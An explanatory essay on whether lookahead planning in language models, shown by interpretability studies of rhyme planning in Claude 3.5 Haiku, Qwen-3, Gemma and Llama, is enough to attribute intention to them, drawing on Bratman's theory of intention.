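# Whether lookahead planning in a neural network is enough to attribute intent to it

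## What planning is, and what intention is thought to add

A neural network does lookahead planning when it represents a later state, such as a word it has yet to write or a chess move several turns off, and uses that representation to choose the steps that lead there. Researchers have reported such planning in both language models and game-playing programs. The philosophical question is whether this is enough for the network to intend the outcome it steers toward, in anything like the way a person intends to catch a train.

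In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the first line of a rhyming couplet to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They found internal activity representing "rabbit" before the model had produced any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". One might say the model intended to write "rabbit" because the word was there early and the line led up to it, or deny this because the whole process is arithmetic. Supporting either answer requires an account of what that activity does inside the network and what an intention is supposed to be beyond it.

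### Tokens, activations and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each run yields probabilities for only the next token, so one might naturally suppose that the model improvises, with the end of a line decided only when the text reaches it.

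A network that outputs one token at a time could still plan ahead because of how it computes each output, though this doesn't show that it does. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, text passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer each token position has its own long list of numbers, called activations. Some components work on one position at a time, while attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The network can therefore compute something at a line break that has no effect on the next token, and attention can carry that result forward to influence a token ten positions later.

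A network's activations are hard to interpret because a single unit typically responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce part of the first one's computation using 30 million units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these units respond to one recognisable concept, and researchers call such a unit or direction a feature. People name each feature after looking at the passages of text in which it is most active. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Because the graph describes the second network, Lindsey and colleagues use it to form hypotheses about the original network, then test them on the original.

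Researchers can test for planning in two different ways. The first is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information from the network's activations, such as the rhyme sound of a line the model has yet to write. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, yet the task needs no planning. The same mistake is possible with rhyme. If the first line ends in "grab it", a capable enough classifier could extract the sound the next line has to end on from any decent record of those words.

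In an intervention, researchers change a model's activations and observe what happens. They can set a feature to zero (ablation), push the activations in a chosen direction (steering), or copy in activations from a run on different text (patching). If the later word changes, the activity at that spot influenced it. Probing and intervention can give very different results. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) probed models from three families and could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, more clearly in the larger models. When they patched the same spot, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it.

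Interventions can mislead, because a strong enough one may produce behaviour that the network never shows unaided. Removing activity that arose on its own is therefore better evidence about ordinary operation than injecting something new. It also helps to know what happens when researchers alter features at random.

### Three conditions on planning

Lookahead planning requires a network to represent a later state, the target. That representation must help bring the target about and shape the steps in between so that they lead there. Hanna and Ameisen call the causal link from the representation to the target forward planning, and the representation's effect on the intermediate steps backward planning. Suppose a representation *r* forms at position *n* and stands for a target *g*, which appears at a later position *m*. If the network plans forward, changing *r* to stand for a different target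 *g′* will make *g′* more likely at *m*. If it plans backward, the same change will alter the tokens between *n* and *m* to ones that suit *g′*.

The condition on the intermediate steps is the main one that distinguishes planning from merely having the answer early. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is" and then "Austin" may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. Hanna and Ameisen don't count this as backward planning, and they seem right not to, because "is" would have come next whatever the capital was.

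"Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an" and then "accountant", so the article comes first but depends on the noun. In Alibaba's openly published Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun already active at "is". Zeroing these features lowered performance in cases where a model had chosen the right article. Multiplying them by five sharply raised performance in cases where a model had chosen the wrong one, while multiplying random features gave no such improvement. Both effects appeared almost entirely with "an". That makes sense if the models produce "a" by default and the coming noun matters only when it has to override that default.

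One deflationary explanation is that the "accountant" feature boosts "an" directly, because it points in roughly the same direction as that word. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so a good part of it must normally run through other features that promote the article. Another possibility is that the model handles "an accountant" as a single chunk, in which case it doesn't choose the noun before the article. That is less plausible for a similar result, in which the number of dogs left in a story determines whether the model writes "is" or "are".

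Researchers define planning differently. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a feature as planning for a future token if it encodes that token and influences the tokens before it, meaning that it changes both the next token and the tokens between that one and the future token. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for successful planning, requiring the intermediate tokens to make the target more likely. The difference matters because removing almost any component might scramble the middle of a sentence, which doesn't show that the component was steering the sentence toward a target. When an intervention changes the target, changes in the intermediate tokens are evidence of planning if they fit the new target.

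Even on the stricter reading, the conditions are easy to meet. The target can be just one word further on, and the network need not compare alternatives or keep the target for any length of time. Nothing in the feature itself marks it as a goal either. Hanna and Ameisen observe that the "accountant" feature appears simply to represent the word, and not specifically in planning contexts. Any plan here would therefore consist in what the representation does on this occasion.

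A car's route planner is a useful control case. When the driver enters an address, the device forms a representation of the destination and computes a route to it. The destination explains the directions, since a different address would produce a different instruction at the next junction, and the directions help the car get there. If the driver misses a turning, the device computes a new route to the same place. The route planner therefore meets a version of all three conditions, but few people would say that it intends to arrive; they would attribute that intention to the driver.

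Most of our reluctance to attribute intention to the route planner would probably remain if the same software controlled the steering and brakes, so the driver's role is probably not the main reason for it. The case doesn't refute the view that steering toward a represented target already is intention. Someone who holds that view must accept that the route planner has a very simple intention, but can attribute the reluctance to our habit of using the word for people. Anyone who wants to claim more for the language model than for the car needs evidence of something that the route planner lacks.

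### What an intention adds

Intentionality is easily confused with intention. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the property of being about something, which maps and sentences have as well as minds, and which has no special connection with intending to act. The "rabbit" feature may well be about rabbits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that a language model's words are about things because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. As the overview points out, even if Grindrod is right, it remains open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally. Representing a target gives the network something to aim at, but doesn't settle whether the network aims at it.

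The most useful account of that further question comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, whose book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans. A desire bears on what a person will do, but it competes with other desires and may lose. Intentions, by contrast, are "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). A pro-attitude is any state of being in favour of something, including a desire, so intentions differ from desires in being conduct-controlling. When the time comes and nothing has changed, a person who intends to do something normally does it, or at least tries.

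Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, uses an example to show how intending differs from wanting. If I know there isn't time today both to play basketball and to finish a paper, I can rationally want to do both, but I can't rationally intend to do both. Intentions have to be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, because they are supposed to combine into a plan that someone could carry out.

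On Bratman's account, a person's existing plans also determine which questions he needs to answer and which answers are admissible. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) uses the running example of Bratman's intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will go, so he now has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before he weighs any pros and cons. A cab or a bus after the meeting would work, so he compares only those two for speed and cost.

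He also doesn't reopen the question of flying home every time he learns something new. Bratman calls this resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention, and explains it by the limits of creatures like us. Deliberation takes time, and other people (a spouse meeting the plane, for example) arrange their own affairs around what we have settled. The resistance has limits, since someone who comes to believe that the flight is impossible has to think again. Within those limits, it will often be reasonable to act on an intention even though reconsidering would have led to a different choice, because the gain from switching wouldn't justify the time and effort of reconsidering. The term commitment means that the plan stays stable, rules out what is incompatible with it, and is revised when there is a reason to revise it.

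The route planner seems to differ from the driver here. It keeps the destination fixed, but only because it has no way to reconsider it. It could in principle keep the route fixed too, but it recalculates the route whenever the traffic data change. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) made a similar point when they described the "planning problem" in artificial intelligence as the problem of automating means-end reasoning, which a route planner does very well. They proposed an architecture in which an agent's plans also constrain how much reasoning the agent still has to do.

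*The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) defends a rival to Bratman's theory, in which an intention is a desire paired with a belief. On that view there may be no separate commitment to look for, but the network would still need a desire, and it is far from obvious that a "rabbit" feature is one. Bratman also allows, based on an example about video games, that a person can hit a target intentionally without intending to hit it. So "the model wrote 'rabbit' intentionally" and "the model intended to write 'rabbit'" are separate claims, and evidence for one may not be enough to establish the other.

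### From steering to intending

The argument that lookahead planning is enough for intention runs like this:

1. The network represents a later state before reaching it.
2. That representation helps to bring the later state about.
3. The same representation shapes the steps in between so that they lead to that state.
4. A network of which all this is true is steering toward a represented target.
5. Steering toward a represented target is sufficient for intending it.
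6. So the network intends the later state.

Experiments bear on premises 1 to 3, one network and one kind of task at a time. No experiment on activations could establish premise 5, because it is a claim about what intention is. Any account of intention that accepts it is a minimal account. The premise is not self-evident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers of action try to explain what makes a movement count as carrying out an intention by appealing to forms of guidance found outside intentional action. If guidance exists outside intentional action, guidance alone can't be sufficient for it. A defender of premise 5 could answer that those simpler forms of guidance involve no represented target. That may be true of an eye's pupil adjusting to the light, but the route planner does represent a target.

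An opponent who grants the experimental results can still resist the conclusion at three places.

An objection to premise 4 is that the represented future may be a forecast and not an aim. A language model learns by predicting text, and activity that stands for "rabbit" could be an estimate of how a couplet like this one will end. Like an aim, such an estimate would affect the intermediate words, because different endings need different words leading up to them. A meteorologist who expects rain and therefore wet pavements is not trying to make it rain. But the comparison is imperfect, because the meteorologist's forecast has no influence on the weather, whereas the model's own output makes its forecast come true.

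An opponent may also object that the aim may lack commitment. This objection accepts that the network steers but denies premise 5, on the ground that a target can govern a whole line of verse without settling anything in Bratman's sense. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) makes a similar contrast for chatbots in general. It holds that forming an intention commits an agent to certain conditions, actions and outcomes, whereas chatbots use methods from decision theory to turn a model of reward into approximately optimal choices. This describes the system as a whole and leaves open whether a particular target, once formed at a line break, behaves like a commitment for the few words that follow.

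Another objection to premise 5 is that the goal, even if stable, may not be the model's own. The destination in the route planner belongs to the driver, who chose it and can change it, and the device would work equally well with any other address. Likewise, a model writes a couplet because a user requested one, and rhymes because training made it a system that rhymes. On this objection, the model lacks ownership, the relation that makes a goal the agent's own and not merely one operating in it. But an outside origin can't be what rules out ownership, because people get many of their goals from parents and employers and still intend them.

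## Planned rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A couplet about a rabbit is the best-known evidence that a language model plans ahead. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the planned word, "rabbit", back to the sounds that led to it, then altered the plan to see what the model would write instead.

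The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise, writing word by word until the end of the line, where features for the rhyme and the topic would together make "rabbit" the most likely word. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, the team had set out to show that the model didn't plan. That makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation of the result, although the strength of the evidence still depends heavily on how they found the "rabbit" activity.

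### Building an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that work on one token position at a time. At each layer, the transcoder receives the same activations as the MLP and has to reproduce the MLP's output.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion methods paper, describes how the transcoder is trained. Training penalizes the transcoder for differences between its output and the MLP's, and for having many features active at once. A feature also stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. In the version for Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active on an average token, which is few enough for people to study.

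Each feature takes its input from a single layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one, hence "cross-layer". This shortens the explanations, because an ordinary transcoder produces a chain of near-identical features when several layers amplify the same concept in turn. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, seven steps in a row all stand for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer version reduces them to features in the first layer. But if the original network really does work through those seven steps, the shorter explanation misdescribes it.

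The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. For any one prompt, they therefore add back whatever the transcoder missed. They also hold the attention pattern (how much each position draws on each earlier one) at its values from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the model gives the same output as Haiku on that prompt, so the matching output is no evidence that the two models reach it in the same way.

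With attention fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is simple arithmetic. If a feature has activity *a*, and its connection to a later feature has weight *w*, it contributes *a* × *w*. The later feature's input is the sum of all such contributions:

*h* = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

Researchers can trace the output "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it, then to what contributed to each of those features, and so on to the words of the prompt. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but which nobody can interpret or trace further back.

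Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. An algorithm prunes it, typically to a tenth of the nodes, losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. People then group the remaining features with similar roles by hand, so "rabbit" in the finished diagram stands for several features.

Researchers who group features this way may see what they hope to see. Lindsey and colleagues therefore settled the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, and they carried out the interventions on Haiku itself. Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the technique holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on other features up to that layer must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in what the model writes, which the technique doesn't guarantee.

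### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

In the graph for "rabbit", the path begins at "it", the last word of the first line. Features active there activate features for a rhyme sound, which Lindsey and colleagues label "eet/it/et". The sound features activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". These word features are active on the newline token between the two lines, before the model has produced any of the second line. They then promote features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit".

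The full graph is more complicated, with other features that promote the opening sounds of possible endings, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" shares with "grab". Lindsey and colleagues also found a late-layer feature that is typically active just before "rabbit" but makes that word less likely. They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they aren't sure.

The word "carrot" may well help activate "rabbit" by association, but association without planning wouldn't explain "habit", which rhymes with "grab it" and has nothing to do with carrots. It also wouldn't explain why the path runs through the rhyme sound.

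So far this is evidence only of forward planning, since the model might choose its last word early and then write the rest of the line without regard to it. To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues drew another graph, starting from "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features appeared in it, and they promoted a group of features that are active before phrases such as "like a". This group helped to produce "like", which sets up a comparison and so makes it easier to bring a rabbit into a line about a hungry man.

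The "rabbit" features are active only on the newline, not while the model writes "His hunger was like a starving", so attention has to carry their influence to the later positions that depend on them. In this respect the plan is more like a note at the top of a page than a thought someone keeps in mind throughout.

### Replacing the target

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features and had the model write the line again, it wrote a line ending in "habit". The words leading up to the ending also changed, to ones that suit "habit". If the "rabbit" features affected only the last word, one would expect something like "His hunger was like a starving habit". The fit between the new ending and the changed words before it is strong evidence of backward planning in this couplet.

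To suppress features in these experiments, the researchers generally set them to a negative multiple of their original activity. This pushes the model away from "rabbit" as well as removing the support for it, so the intervention does more than remove activity that arose on its own. But a push away from "rabbit" doesn't by itself explain why the model turned to "habit". The researchers hadn't injected "habit", and the graph had already shown it as a candidate at the newline.

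Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model considers several alternatives and doesn't simply predict its own future output. This seems to go further than the experiment supports. If "rabbit" was the strongest candidate and "habit" the next strongest, the model would produce "habit" once "rabbit" was suppressed, even if no step in the computation compared the two.

They also tested where in the text the plan has its effect. Intervening at one token at a time, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit", added a feature for "green" from a different poem, and measured the probability of a different last word. Only the intervention at the newline had any effect, so the newline is the planning site for this couplet.

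Suppressing the "rabbit" features anywhere but the newline unsurprisingly changed nothing, because they are active only there. Adding the "green" feature anywhere but the newline also changed nothing, which is more informative. If the feature simply made the word "green" more likely to come next, adding it just before the last word should have worked best. The feature seems to influence the ending through the line that the model goes on to write.

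This test used only one poem, however. Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues report neither steering strengths nor baseline probabilities for it. The strength could matter because an intervention that has no effect at a given token might have one there at a higher strength. In Jacopin's own experiments on small open models, the most effective strength differed by a factor of 25 between set-ups. Without the original settings, it is hard to know how sharply the effect is confined to the newline.

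### Injecting a target into 25 poems

Lindsey and colleagues also took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the features for "rabbit" and "green". The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, they presumably counted the two words separately, which would give 35 cases out of 50.

Very few of these poems would otherwise have ended in "rabbit" or "green", so the effect is large, and it isn't limited to the carrot couplet. Some of the new lines also build toward the injected word. After the opening "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", the model with "rabbit" injected wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", where "hop and bounce" makes sense only because the line ends in "rabbit".

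In other samples, the rest of the line hardly prepares for the last word. One poem about a bot named Claude includes the line "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted as well. The 70% figure measures how often the injected target appeared as the last word, not how often the model shaped the rest of the line to suit it. The printed samples suggest that this shaping varied a lot.

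The injected words usually ruin the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues print eight altered lines, and none of them rhymes with the line before. In Anthropic's carrot couplet, injecting "green" likewise gave a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Normally, the rhyme sound activates the candidate words. Injection bypasses that stage, and no later step seems to reject a target for failing to rhyme. The model may have such a check that a strong injection overwhelms, but in these samples it writes toward the injected word even though that word doesn't complete the rhyme, which is the purpose of having a target.

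One of the lines shown as a success doesn't end in the injected word. Given "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall," and an injection of "rabbit", the model wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare." If this line counted toward the 70%, the criterion was looser than an exact match. "Hare" doesn't rhyme with "fall" either, so rhyme can't have prompted the substitution. Perhaps the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word. That would be enough to steer the meaning of a line, but a rhyme needs one particular word, and a model that relied on this feature alone would sometimes miss the rhyme.

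### How far the evidence reaches

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have failed to capture the relevant features in the other half, or that the model may not always plan. The first explanation is a real possibility, since Ameisen and colleagues report a reconstruction error of 21.7% for the Haiku transcoder, which leaves a good deal of activity that no feature accounts for. But the model may equally have improvised. The experiments show that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

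Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where the method had worked. They describe these cases as existence proofs. That is enough to support the claim that lookahead planning occurs in a language model, but the rabbit couplet shouldn't be taken as typical of how Haiku writes.

The replacement model also may not work the same way as the original. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Long chains of influence are therefore the least secure part of any attribution graph. The change from "rabbit" to "habit" is better evidence than the graph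 because it happened in Haiku's own output.

The graph leaves a larger gap around attention because it takes the attention pattern as given. It can show information passing from the newline to the end of the line, but not why the last position attended to the newline. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph for that question traces the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

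The analysis of the couplet doesn't explain why "rabbit" comes out as the seventh word and not the third. This matters for planning because a system that steers toward a target needs some way to produce it at the right time. Hanna and Ameisen later found a partial answer in the Qwen-3 models, where features that represent being near the end of a line redirect attention to an earlier line ending, but nobody has shown that Haiku does the same.

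Lindsey and colleagues found that the model generally represents planned words in much the same way as words it is reading. The "green" planning feature, for example, is also active on the word "green" in a variety of contexts, including misspellings. As with the "accountant" feature in Qwen-3, the feature alone doesn't show whether a word is a target or merely mentioned. "Rabbit" can be treated as a target because its feature is active before the word has appeared anywhere in the text, and because suppressing the feature changes both the line's ending and the words that lead to it.

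These findings concern one fairly small model from October 2024, which was then Anthropic's lightweight option. Anthropic has since released newer generations. The model and its transcoder are proprietary, and Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from end to end. Researchers have since applied transcoders to open models, some newer than Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen-3 models begin the second line of a couplet with little planning, and Jacopin found no plan at the newline in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models he tested, and accepts that he can't draw conclusions about Haiku from his results. Neither study covers a newer Claude model.

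## Tests of planned rhymes in other language models

In 2026, three research teams looked for planned rhymes in open models and reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and call implicit planning universal. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models and found that even the largest seldom plans far ahead. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that relies on rhyme information at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues located the planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

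All three teams found that, at least in the larger models, activity at the end of the first line controls how the second line ends. They disagree mainly about whether this counts as planning, because the rhyme sound is also a property of the line the model has just read.

### Steering a couplet toward another rhyme

Maar and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to run on many models, so they did without transcoders. They chose ten rhyme families (sets of words that all rhyme with one another) and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They ran 85 of the lines in each family through a model and averaged its activations at a single token. The difference between two such averages gives a steering vector from family A to family B:

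*s* = *m* × (mean activation for B lines − mean activation for A lines)

With *m* = 1, adding *s* moves the average A line to where the average B line sits. Maar and colleagues set *m* to 1.5 because slightly larger values worked more consistently. (Their printed formula has sums where their text describes means. Sums over 85 lines would make the vector 85 times as long, so the text is presumably right.)

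They add the vector at only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, before the model writes the second line. Given "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B continued without steering with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produce the correct rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were two small models that rhyme badly even without steering.

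This shows that something at the end of the first line controls a word several tokens later. To find out whether the words in between lead up to it, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill the gap. Suppose the remaining text is "And stood for years, enduring every". If the model built that line to end in an "-ick" word, then "trick" should be a likely completion even with "brick" deleted. They defined chance as the average rate at which the regenerated word fell into one of the other rhyme families. Every model produced a word from the original family more often than that. After steering, the regenerated word fell into the new family about as often as it fell into the original one without steering, so the words in the steered lines do seem to lead up to the new endings.

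Beating chance is fairly weak evidence of planning, though, and subject matter could explain some of the result. A couplet whose first line ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line about darkness may well end in "light" whether or not the model planned the rhyme. The steered couplets partly control for this because the first line stays the same. But the steering vector comes from whole lines, so it may reflect some of what "-ight" lines tend to be about as well as how they sound.

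The preparation also seems to come late in the second line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced most of it to two attention heads (parts of an attention layer). When they copied only these two heads' outputs from a steered model into an unsteered one, they recovered between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the next word in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they have a substantial effect only at certain positions, usually near the end of the second line.

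At the end of the first line, the models seem to represent a sound more than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma2 9B toward "night" and away from "light", or the reverse, they could shift the probability of the chosen word by at most 20%. In Gemma3 27B, the shift reached 50%. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku. A sound constrains the rest of the line much less than a word does, because many endings share the same sound.

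### Choosing an article before its noun

Maar and colleagues also tested the choice between "a" and "an". They wrote questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" or "whale", then steered the models from one noun toward the other at the end of the question. Steering from a noun that starts with a vowel to one that starts with a consonant made "an" less common and "a" more common, and steering the other way had the opposite effect. This held in all 23 models and is the main reason Maar and colleagues think implicit planning extends beyond poetry.

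The change of article could have a simpler cause. The vector comes from questions whose answers take different articles, so it might directly make "a" more likely as well as "whale". Hanna and Ameisen's "accountant" experiment is more informative because it controlled for this direct effect.

Maar and colleagues have a better control for the counting question "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" Gemma3 27B normally answers that there "are 3". Steering the model toward an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Typing "is" into the prompt never produced "1", so the steering must have changed the number by some route other than the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this prompt, however. Across the test questions, it changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases and never from 1 to 3.

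The same control would fail in some other models. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the incorrect verb "is", Qwen-3 14B and 32B tended to write "1" to agree with it. Smaller Qwen-3 models kept the correct number whichever verb they were given, and when no verb was supplied they produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". These smaller models can work out the number, but it doesn't affect the verb they write before it.

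Performance on Hanna and Ameisen's "a"/"an" task also depends on model size. They wrote descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which need "an". Qwen-3 14B wrote "an" for more than 80% of those, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models fell in between, and they had far fewer active features for the upcoming noun when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they got it right. Amplifying such features corrects many of the errors, so these models already seem to have the link from noun to article, but the noun's features are often not active enough to trigger it.

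A Spanish version, where the article has to match the noun's gender, worked much less well. The models had few features for the coming noun, and changing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 has no single planning mechanism and learns to plan for one task at a time, starting with the tasks that matter most in training. Lookahead planning can therefore support attributing an intention to a model only for a particular task, if at all.

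### Rhyme features in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines of couplets and had each Qwen-3 model write the second. The 14B model rhymed perfectly about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features at the end of the first line that stand for its rhyme sound, reversed them (multiplying by −3), and amplified the features of a different sound sevenfold. The two largest models they steered, 8B and 14B, switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. They count this as forward planning, and the effect is substantial given that the models often miss the rhyme even without steering.

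Their test for backward planning used two versions of the second line, one written with steering and one without. They removed the last word of each and had the steered model complete both. If the model had written the steered line to suit the new rhyme, that line should have made the new rhyme more likely, but which line the model completed made almost no difference. Steering did change words in the middle of the line, so counting changed words would have suggested backward planning where this test found little.

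The attribution graphs suggest this is because these models mostly look up the rhyme sound near the end of the line, when it is needed. Someone improvising verse might do the same and still rhyme most of the time.

Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over shorter distances. In a minority of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a particular word was active a few tokens before the word appeared, often where the rhyming word needed a few words to lead into it, as in "in the night". When they used such features to steer models continuing children's stories, the models sometimes wrote whole phrases to fit the word in, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but it remained uncommon and depended on the strength of the steering.

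### Readable at the newline, used in one model

Ma and Rui began with probes and found that, on ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies alone. A probe at the newline predicted the rhyme word far better than the probe on ordinary text did, although the rhyme word comes about eight tokens later on average. They also compared the newline with the next position. The newline's advantage grew with model size and was clear in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

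A high score could mean that the model has chosen a rhyme. It could also mean that, at the newline, the model attended to the last word of the first line and stored information about its sound that no later step uses. To distinguish these possibilities, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts that differ only in that last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activations at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table gives the results of copying the activations at every layer at once.

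| Model | Second lines taking the other rhyme, last word patched | Second lines taking the other rhyme, newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the newline was nearly as effective, redirecting 63% of the rhymes at the best layer (95% interval 48% to 78%). Patching the last word works in the early layers and largely stops working around layer 30, where patching the newline starts to work. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. The interval is wide because they used only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. When they repeated the comparison with steering vectors and far more data, newline steering redirected 85% to 95% of the rhymes across layers 30 to 40, so the effect seems well supported.

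The researchers also traced how information about the rhyme sound reaches the newline. They replaced only the last word of the "fright" prompt and recorded the outputs of certain attention heads at the newline. They then ran the original prompt with only those recorded outputs inserted. Any change in the rhyme therefore had to come from information that those heads had carried from the last word to the newline. Inserting the outputs of five heads redirected 57% of the rhymes, about 90% as many as replacing the newline's whole state had. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads redirected none.

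The result for Llama-3.1-70B matters more for the question of intention. When Ma and Rui replaced everything the model had computed at the newline with the corresponding state from a poem with a different rhyme, the ending almost never switched to that rhyme. This counts against saying that the model had its rhyme in mind at the newline, as one might from the probe alone.

Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap outside poetry. They repeated an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had treated being able to read future content from a model's activations as evidence of planning. In the experiment, a model continues a story by introducing an animal. In some models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict the animal reasonably well. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced the activations there with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in under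 10% of cases. The stories also didn't build up to their animals. For example, one introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description would fit many other animals.

A failed patch doesn't prove that the model never uses the information at the newline. The last word of the first line is still in the text, and the model can get the rhyme from it directly at later tokens. The information at the newline might be a backup that matters only when the model can't access that word. Maar and colleagues tested something close to this in Gemma3 27B by blocking attention to particular tokens. The model could still rhyme well when either the last word or the newline was blocked, but not when both were. So even the model with the clearest planning site at the newline can rhyme without it.

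This makes it harder to tell what the newline does when nobody intervenes. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the representation there might have an influence only when researchers insert it. The blocking experiment, which removed something the model produced on its own, gives some reason to think otherwise. Second lines led up to their rhymes best when the model could attend to both tokens, though the difference was modest.

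### Why the verdicts differ

Steering or patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in most of the models tested by Maar and colleagues and by Ma and Rui. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents its planned rhyme at that word, while Ma and Rui take it as evidence that the model keeps using the word it has to rhyme with. Ma and Rui therefore don't count the word as the kind of planning site they were looking for.

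Ma and Rui's reading seems better for this position. A model that has read "brick" must represent that word, and altering the representation may just change which word the model has in effect read. A person shown "pain" instead of "brick" would also write a different rhyme, but we couldn't infer from that when they chose it. Maar and colleagues report that steering at the last word typically works in the lower layers. Four of the five successful last-word patches that Ma and Rui print as examples are in the first three layers, where the model has had little chance to plan.

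The newline is a better place to look for a planned rhyme because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from elsewhere. But that information may be only a copy of the cue. "Ends like *fright*" could describe either the line already written or the line to come, and the patching results don't distinguish the two. Features for particular candidate words, like those in Haiku, are harder to explain as copies because "rabbit" and "habit" don't appear in the first line.

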